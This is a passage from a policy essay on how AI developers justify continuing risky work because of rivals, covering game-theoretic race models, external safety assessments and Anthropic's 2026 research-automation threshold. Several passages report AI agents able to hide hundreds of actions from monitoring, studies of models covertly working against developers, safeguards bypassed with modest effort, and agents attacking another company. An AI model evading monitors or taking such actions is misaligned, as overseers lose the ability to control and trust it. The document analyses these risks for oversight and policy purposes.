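It therefore matters whether a rival's danger is really fixed. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as arguing that its own risks look relatively lower given those "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". "Unavoidably" is fair if the rival would go ahead whatever Anthropic did. But if the rival is making the same argument about Anthropic, each company is treating the other's danger as unavoidable when the other might be willing to remove it. With the earlier figures, they would together create a 17.2% risk, each citing the other as its reason. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge when its models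 pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is limited, which would inform the public of the 17.2% risk but not reduce it.

### Confirming what a rival has released

Step 1 of the baseline argument requires evidence that the rival has lapsed, and developers can get a good deal of it when the rival's model is public. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI's results, published that August, covered how well Anthropic's models followed instructions, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, avoided false statements and refrained from scheming.

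A test like this can show that a model gives dangerous help when asked, but it is less useful for showing that the rival's safeguards are weaker overall. Williams and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour may not reveal everything its developer did before release, and that companies can reach the same level of protection by different methods. Refusals can also hide how capable a model is. Still, other people can repeat the tests, and the rival can dispute the results by publishing its own.

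### Confirming what happens inside

Outsiders cannot test a research system that never leaves the company. To confirm a lapse at the research automation threshold, a developer would have to know how much of its research the rival has automated, how much this has sped up progress, and what prevents those systems from misbehaving or being stolen.

The most accessible source of information about a rival is the rival itself. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published an account of its safeguards that covers isolated environments during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use. Anthropic can't check this account. Claims about capability are no easier to verify, and a company may exaggerate them to impress customers or investors.

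Independent assessors can see much more. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these assessors can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems when an assessment requires it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this.

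A developer would need this kind of evidence about its rival but may see little of it. The blogger thezvi quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

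Some researchers also doubt that the assessors will see enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI has pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards for such assessments exist yet.

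Rivals may learn little from even an in-depth review, as an earlier pilot shows. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

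Another developer could hardly have used that summary to confirm a lapse. It described the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, three months earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the review. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. At the research automation threshold, three months could be long enough for both the models and the safeguards to change completely. The flaw also didn't show that any other company's monitoring was better.

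The Straits Times also reports that AI companies worry about evaluators passing proprietary information to competitors. This worry gives the companies another reason to withhold the details a competitor would need to justify invoking a clause. An auditor trusted by both companies could avoid this problem by reporting only which company's safeguards were stronger.

Competitor-conduct clauses could even discourage companies from letting outsiders in. OpenAI did so, and the outsiders found a serious flaw. A company that had refused would have given its rivals less to cite. If developers lower their safeguards only when they can prove a rival's lapse, they will mostly be responding to companies that let people look, which may be among the more careful ones.

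### What happens when a developer guesses

Without good evidence, a developer can overestimate what a rival's systems can do (which Williams and colleagues call a false positive) or underestimate how well the rival protects them (a false negative). Either mistake can lead the developer to lower its safeguards when it shouldn't. Williams and colleagues also warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate their competitors', and that competitive pressure makes this worse.

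A developer with more rivals is more likely to lower its standard by mistake, because one careless rival can be enough to justify doing so. If a developer assesses five careful rivals and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given one has lapsed, the chance of at least one such error is about 41%, assuming the errors are independent.

A company that wrongly believes its rival is careless can also lead that rival to lower its safeguards. Imagine two careful companies, each with a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 4%. The first wrongly decides that the second is careless and lowers its own safeguards, raising its risk to 8% and the total to almost 10%. The second can now cite a real lapse by the first. If it relaxes its safeguards until its own risk is 7%, it is still the more protective of the two, but the total is over 14%.

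The opposite mistake is to keep full safeguards because the developer can't prove that a careless rival has lapsed. With the earlier figures, the total risk is then 11.8% instead of 17.2%, but the developer loses time to its rival.

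## Does stopping alone make the outcome worse?

A developer whose own systems add risk could still be right to go ahead if stopping would add more. This is the leadership argument, and Anthropic's policy now rests on it. Karnofsky, who led the policy's February 2026 rewrite, makes the fullest case for it in his post *responsible scaling policy v3*, writing for himself and not the company. The argument is that if Anthropic stopped, other developers would carry on, and Anthropic would lose its place near the front, along with much of its ability to do safety research and influence how others build AI. Less careful companies would take the lead, and the world would be less safe than if Anthropic had continued.

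### Whether others would carry on

Karnofsky thinks some companies "not terribly far behind the frontier" would see a pause by one developer as an opportunity, not a warning. He expects the pause would also help them raise money and recruit staff.

The main objection is that a pause could change what others do. Governments have reason to believe a company is sincere if it gives up months of progress, because a company that was only posturing would not do that. Williams and Freund argue that such a signal could have spurred action on the underlying problem, which is that no developer wants to slow down alone.

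Karnofsky replies that a developer will probably stop being able to show that the risk is low long before it can convince anyone that the risk is high. Anthropic was in that position on the risk from biological weapons for at least nine months. A company that stopped during such a period would have little proof that the risk was high, and he expects that stopping would "simply make us look deluded and over-alarmist". He adds that the leader in a race can most credibly offer a draw, because the others are more willing to accept one if they don't expect to win.

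Karnofsky had tied that reply to the politics of the time, and it was weaker by the end of the year than it had been in February. In September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support. A company that stopped now would look less eccentric. But Alberto also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", so a pause might persuade rivals but not the government.

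Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI has since paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, it said it did so at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The pause is a counterexample to the broader claim that nobody will stop while rivals continue. It doesn't quite refute Karnofsky's prediction, because it followed a series of security incidents and OpenAI didn't present it as something its framework required.

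### What a developer loses by stopping

A developer can lose its lead during a short pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile summary of Amodei's November essay, reports him as writing that American frontier laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a rival has automated its research and makes two years of normal progress each year, a developer level with it that stops for six months falls behind by a year's worth of normal progress. If the developer then resumes at the rival's speed, it stays six months behind.

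Falling behind would not immediately end a company's safety research, though. A company that stops training new models still has its existing models, its researchers and, for a while, its customers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

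Karnofsky would answer that some of the main risks may not emerge until AI systems are highly advanced, so a laboratory that stays behind for years may be studying the wrong systems. It may also run short of money as customers move to better models. This is a reasonable argument against dropping out for good, but a much weaker one against pausing for a few months. When Anthropic announced a six-week delay in November, its shares rose by about 9% that day, according to CNBC figures quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. A single day's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

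A developer doesn't have to be in first place to have influence either. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practices at one company put pressure on the others to adopt them. Amodei writes that this is most powerful if the company is leading but still works to some extent if it isn't. He concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". A developer that gives up its lead would lose some influence, but it would also stop pushing its rivals to go faster.

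### How much influence a developer would need

Let q be the chance that a rival's systems cause a catastrophe if the developer stops. If the developer goes ahead, its own systems carry a risk p, and its influence changes the rival's risk from q to r. If the two risks are independent, as in the previous section's formula, the total risk of going ahead is p + r(1 − p). Going ahead is safer than stopping only if

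r < (q − p)/(1 − p)

If q is 20% and p is 5%, the rival's risk has to fall below about 15.8%. The next table keeps q at 20% and varies the developer's own risk, again using illustrative figures.

| Developer's own risk (p) | Rival's risk must fall below | Share of the rival's risk that influence must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.2% | 4% |
| 5% | 15.8% | 21% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 44% |
| 15% | 5.9% | 71% |
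| 20% | No level is low enough | Even 100% is not enough |

A very safe developer needs only a little influence over its rival to justify going ahead, but one that is no safer than its rival can't justify it even if it makes the rival perfectly safe.

Invoking a competitor-conduct clause makes the test harder to pass. If lower safeguards raise the developer's own risk from 5% to 10%, its influence has to remove 44% of the rival's risk instead of 21%. The developer is also setting a worse example, so its influence will probably do less good than before.

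The requirement is also harder to meet when the developer can influence only some of its rivals. Suppose two rivals, each with a risk of about 10.6%, together make up the 20%. If one of them ignores the developer completely, the other has to cut its risk nearly in half, to less than 5.9%. And if competition makes a rival hurry, the developer's presence raises that rival's risk. If the rival's risk rose from 20% to 22%, going ahead would bring the total to almost 26%.

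The calculation favors continuing much more strongly if the first powerful system determines the outcome for everyone. If the developer and its rival are equally likely to finish first, the total risk is the average of p and r. With a p of 5%, the rival's risk could then rise as high as 35% before stopping became the better choice. Anthropic can't easily rely on this version of the argument, because Amodei denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He comes closer to it when he argues against a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

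### Whether one developer makes others safer

Amodei's argument for founding Anthropic was that a company run this way could make AI less dangerous across the industry than it would be without the company. The evidence shows that one company can change what others do, but not how much this lowers the risk they pose.

Safety frameworks are the best-known example. Williams and Freund note that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's and that the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Karnofsky had developed the idea with METR and was promoting it in 2023, so it might have spread without Anthropic. Also, a framework reduces risk only if it changes what the company does.

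Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with pushing researchers to develop classifiers that block attempts to get around Claude's safeguards on chemical and biological weapons, and with getting busy teams across the company to cooperate. A commenter on *responsible scaling policy v3* doubted that this had achieved much, estimating that anyone could still break through the safeguards of almost any model with about ten hours of effort. The commenter admitted spending only about five hours on the question. This is mainly evidence about the risk from Anthropic, not from its rivals.

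The sequence is clearer for outside evaluators' access. In September 2026, Anthropic promised evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI had already hosted evaluators for a pilot that summer, so Anthropic may only have hastened a step OpenAI would have taken anyway.

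Amodei also describes a mechanism that works through recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since the companies compete for the same few researchers, but he gives no checkable examples and has an interest in believing it.

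Bad practices can spread in the same way, so a developer that claims credit for the good examples it sets has to count the bad ones too. OpenAI published its competitor-conduct clause six months after Anthropic broadened its own, though that doesn't prove one caused the other. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding the new reports.

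A rival that lets in evaluators may well become somewhat safer, but the 21% improvement in the example above is a guess. A developer that bases its decision to go ahead on such an estimate should publish the estimate and the reasons for it.

### What the argument obliges a developer to do

If a developer goes ahead only because others won't stop, it should want a rule that stops everyone. Under METR's original proposal for safety frameworks, which Karnofsky quotes, a developer could continue when others posed unacceptable risks only if it had "exhausted other avenues for preventing these risks", including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its work was no longer safe, and it would keep pressing for limits on all developers, including itself.

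Anthropic's record has been mixed since Williams and Freund urged it to push harder for regulation. In October, a draft bill by the company leaked, and AI safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic said it would revise the draft, and six weeks later Amodei published a much stronger set of proposals.

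This obligation also helps outsiders judge whether a developer is sincere. A company that believes the leadership argument gains from even a strict law that binds its rivals. If a developer argues that it can't stop alone but lobbies against rules that would stop everyone, it probably has other reasons for going ahead.

### How a race changes the amount of safety

The rival faces the same decision as the developer, and its answer depends on how close the race is. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this as a competition between several teams to build the first powerful AI, which decides the outcome for all of them. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability level minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is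 also the probability that its AI is safe.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. If e is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can work out how safe it can be without the runner-up choosing to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by d and its safety level is s, the runner-up must choose a safety level just below s − d to overtake it. That level is also the value of winning to the runner-up, which gets (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s is greater than d/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of d/e, or full safety if d/e is 1 or more.

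With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%.

The model supports the leadership argument in some races and contradicts it in others. If a third team is added 0.1 behind the runner-up and the leader then drops out, the runner-up takes over with a lead of only 0.1, and the risk doubles from 40% to 80%. If the runner-up drops out instead, the leader's lead grows to 0.4 and the risk falls to 20%. In a two-team race, the team that remains has no competitor and can choose full safety. So to tell whether its exit would be harmful, a developer has to know its own position and how closely the others are following it.

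In the model, every team fears disaster equally, whereas the leadership argument is based on some companies being careless. A careless company with no competitors might still neglect safety. But the model does show that stopping can relieve the pressure on whoever remains, a benefit missing from the leadership argument.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut safety precautions in the hope of catching up. Developers with competitor-conduct clauses mainly need to know about each other's safeguards, so an auditor could help them most by verifying safeguards while disclosing as little as possible about capabilities.

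### When conditional promises hold

If every developer promises to hold back as long as its rivals do, whether the promises last depends on what the developers want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint restraint to a race. In an assurance game (the stag hunt in the previous section), each developer's favourite outcome is for both to hold back. The numbers below rank the outcomes for one developer, with 4 the best.

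| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It goes ahead alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both go ahead | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

In an assurance game, a conditional promise works if each side believes the other. If the ranks are treated as payoffs, a developer should hold back when it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. If holding back alone were much worse, with a payoff of −5 instead of 1, the developer would need to be more than 87.5% confident. That confidence is harder to reach with several rivals. If a developer is 90% sure that each of five rivals will hold back, and their decisions are independent, it can be only 59% sure that all five will.

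In a prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough, because a developer that expects its rival to hold back still gains by going ahead. Restraint can still last if the developers face the choice repeatedly, each quickly discovers when the other has cheated, and the cheater then loses more than it gained. Automated research makes this harder, because a developer that learns after three months that its rival has broken the agreement may already be too far behind for its response to matter.

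Karnofsky thinks that the race is not a coordination problem and that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model for it. His evidence is that some companies would take advantage of a pause, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too. For him to be right, those companies would have to prefer a race even to a pause that everyone joined. No conditional promise would restrain a rival with that preference, but outside enforcement could.

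OpenAI claims to have the preferences of an assurance game. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, present human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up that control. The company also asks other developers to make the same commitment. Such statements are welcome but weak evidence of its preferences, because a company that intended to exploit its rivals' restraint would also call for restraint. The sacrifice OpenAI says it made when it paused is better evidence.

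An assurance game has two stable outcomes, everyone holding back and everyone going ahead, because nobody wants to be the only one doing either. Developers will therefore tend to stay in whichever outcome they start in under their policies. Under OpenAI's clause, the stricter safeguards apply until somebody is shown to have lapsed. Under Anthropic's current policy, a developer in a close race has no duty to delay until there is strong evidence that all its relevant rivals are careful. Two companies with the same preferences could hold back under OpenAI's clause but race under Anthropic's policy.

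### Two developers who cite each other

Suppose two developers, A and B, both have safeguards that score 8 out of 10, and a rule lets each lower its safeguards to the other's level. If they judge each other correctly, neither may go below 8. But if B's safeguards slip to 5 by accident, A may drop to 5 as well, and nothing in the rule makes either of them return to 8.

Under a rule to stay at least one point stricter than the rival, A could respond to B's lapse by lowering its safeguards to 6. B couldn't then cite A as a reason to weaken its own safeguards further, because A's would still be better, so the decline would stop there.

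The difference between the rules is larger when the developers misjudge each other. In the table below, each underestimates the other by two points, and they take turns lowering their safeguards as far as the rule allows.

| | Match the rival | Stay one point stricter | Stay two points stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A 8, B 8 | A 8, B 8 | A 8, B 8 |
| A moves | A 6, B 8 | A 7, B 8 | A 8, B 8 |
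| B moves | A 6, B 4 | A 7, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |
| A moves | A 2, B 4 | A 5, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |
| B moves | A 2, B 0 | A 5, B 4 | A 8, B 8 |

Under the matching rule, A believes that B is at 6 and goes down to 6. B then believes that A is at 4 and goes down to 4, and so on until both reach zero. Both developers follow the rule sincerely throughout. Requiring a margin of one point slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. A margin of two points prevents it because it is as large as their mistakes.

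A rule to stay stricter than a rival therefore protects safeguards only against errors no larger than the margin it requires. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than a rival but sets no margin, so even a small misjudgement could start the decline if the rival had the same clause. Google DeepMind's standard for accepting weaker security is to match or exceed other models, which leaves no room for error. Both companies would make their provisions safer by setting a minimum margin, or a minimum level of protection that applied whatever their rivals did.

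A promise like Anthropic's to copy a rival's improvements could reverse some of the decline, but only if a rival improves first and the cost is comparable. Karnofsky describes Anthropic's commitments about competitors as a way to signal intentions, and thinks solving a coordination problem would require a different sort of mechanism.

### Proposals for joint limits

Amodei proposed such a mechanism in his September essay. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states, while keeping their restrictions on chip exports to China. The evaluators are meant to make the other promises verifiable, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors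 whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The essay also links to an employees' letter on pacing. Pressure from staff could help if Amodei is right about recruitment, because a company that refused to join would find it harder to hire. But neither employees nor evaluators can make a company hold back if its leadership decides not to.

According to Outlook India, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from public release. At the research automation threshold, an agreement that withheld new capabilities from release but let research continue would achieve little, because the danger begins while the model is still inside the company.

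On 30 November, Amodei asked for legislation requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build its successors. He compared it to the control rod that slows a nuclear reactor. At the pace in OpenAI's definition of Critical self-improvement, a company produces a new generation every four weeks, or thirteen a year. If each generation had to wait 90 days before contributing to the next, the company could produce only about three a year. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trialling with an exemption for safety work, would allow between eight and nine. Evaluators inside a company could also check a waiting period much more easily than compare two companies' safeguards.

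Amodei would also allow the authorities to block training or deployment when a model's capabilities exceed certain limits and its safeguards have not improved to match, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under such a law, the regulator would deal with a careless developer, so its rivals would no longer have a reason to relax their own safeguards in response.

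OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. It called for limits on how far AI can surpass people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The purpose is to let progress continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. With a shared standard, OpenAI would no longer have to decide for itself whether a rival's safeguards were comparable.

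Those thresholds are hard to measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. A company could therefore make its models much better at AI research without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

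Critics object to joint limits for opposing reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. This is a fair concern about a waiting period in particular, because the leader keeps its lead if every company waits equally long. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, fears that the largest companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Representative Greg Casar considers pacing far too weak. He and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

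China is a harder problem for any American rule. If Chinese developers didn't wait but otherwise progressed as fast as American ones, three 90-day waits would use up a nine-month American lead. Amodei proposes slowing them down by blocking their access to chips, chipmaking equipment and foreign data centres. That might preserve the lead, but it could make an agreement less likely. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* had already denounced his September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development.

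Legal obstacles remain even among American companies. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. He wants companies to set voluntary standards while they wait for legislation, but he also argues that even one company withdrawing from its voluntary commitments would endanger the public. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's latest proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

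## What developers did as they reached the threshold in 2026

While Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down, his company was approaching its research automation threshold. Anthropic judged that it was just short of the threshold in August 2026 and past it in November. Over the same months, OpenAI reached its Critical level in cybersecurity, but not in self-improvement. Both companies held back some work and continued the rest. Neither appears to have said publicly that it was lowering its safeguards because of a rival.

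### How close Anthropic was in August

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted a missing response as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

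By August the speedup had become the main question. Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

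Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the unpublished version of the report, which METR read and in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the speedup might plausibly already exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

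METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then, and said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed it.

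Anthropic's August judgement was therefore defensible, but the company explained it poorly to the public, because "less than two" could mean 1.3 or 1.97, and its promises about delaying development apply from two.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

From 12 August to 29 October, METR also ran a second, larger project to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. They didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

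METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also reports that Anthropic, midway through the project, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have been valuable because Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier depends on the safety research it does there.

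METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before then.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
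| Alternative ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of assumptions matters at least as much, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR has two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

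Internal models also raised the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that Anthropic finished training between July and October but did not release. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, points out that the estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card and rose to 1.9 after METR added the recent internal releases. Anthropic's public models alone would have shown less of the acceleration.

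Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other causes playing a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

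METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. It also found that AI was mostly assisting researchers. Models couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on their own, but staff described early signs that this might change.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drove the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others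 to go faster".

This is a good reason for hiding techniques. Anthropic also removed forecasts of future models' performance, and these would soon matter more than anything METR had measured. The reason is weaker for forecasts, because a rival can't learn from a predicted score how to achieve it.

### Whether METR's figures meet Anthropic's test

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence.

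Cotra interprets the test as requiring progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much. But Anthropic also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would expect without significant help from AI, and METR's central figures don't meet that requirement. Suppose the old pace was 100 and the new one is 190. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 90, it accounts for 72, so the pace without AI would be 118 and AI has multiplied it by about 1.6. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to meet this requirement.

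Cotra's comparison is also uncertain because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR measured the new pace against Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest progress over at least three model generations. Brinsa notes that Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Cotra may still be right, since METR's interval extends to 2.8, but the published numbers aren't enough to show it.

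She also estimates how much faster researchers must work for overall progress to double. Computing power still grows at its usual rate, so algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Better algorithms depend on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In a simple model where both matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find once people have found the easy ones, and she thinks this raises the necessary speedup to about 10 times.

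Anthropic's employees gave a similar number in informal polls on the company's chat system. Those using its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and self-reported productivity deserves caution. Anthropic's earlier essay *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers were producing eight times as much code, but said this almost certainly overstated the real productivity gain.

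However, if the polls are even roughly right, they count against Anthropic's earlier estimate that doubling the pace of progress would take about a fortyfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research thought that estimate was far too high, and a twelvefold gain alongside a doubled pace would support its view.

### Three filings in two weeks

Anthropic disclosed its determination in a document for investors. It published the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Zinner compared how the three versions treat the threshold:

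| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it. It had in the past failed to identify an acceleration until afterwards. |
| 10 November | It had determined that it had met the threshold. The sentence about current models was gone. |

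Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. It didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report that accompanied the release of Anthropic's newest model, is dated one day before the last filing. Anthropic wrote in it that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Zinner points out that the two documents are consistent, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the whole company. But a customer who read only the system card would have misunderstood where Anthropic stood.

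Anthropic's wording changed from "may imminently meet" to "have met" in eight days. METR published its reports midway through that period, but the timing doesn't show that METR prompted the change. The US securities regulator may have requested it. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the regulator's staff often ask companies to expand or clarify the risks they disclose, though not every amendment comes from such a request. Anthropic's forecasts may also have changed.

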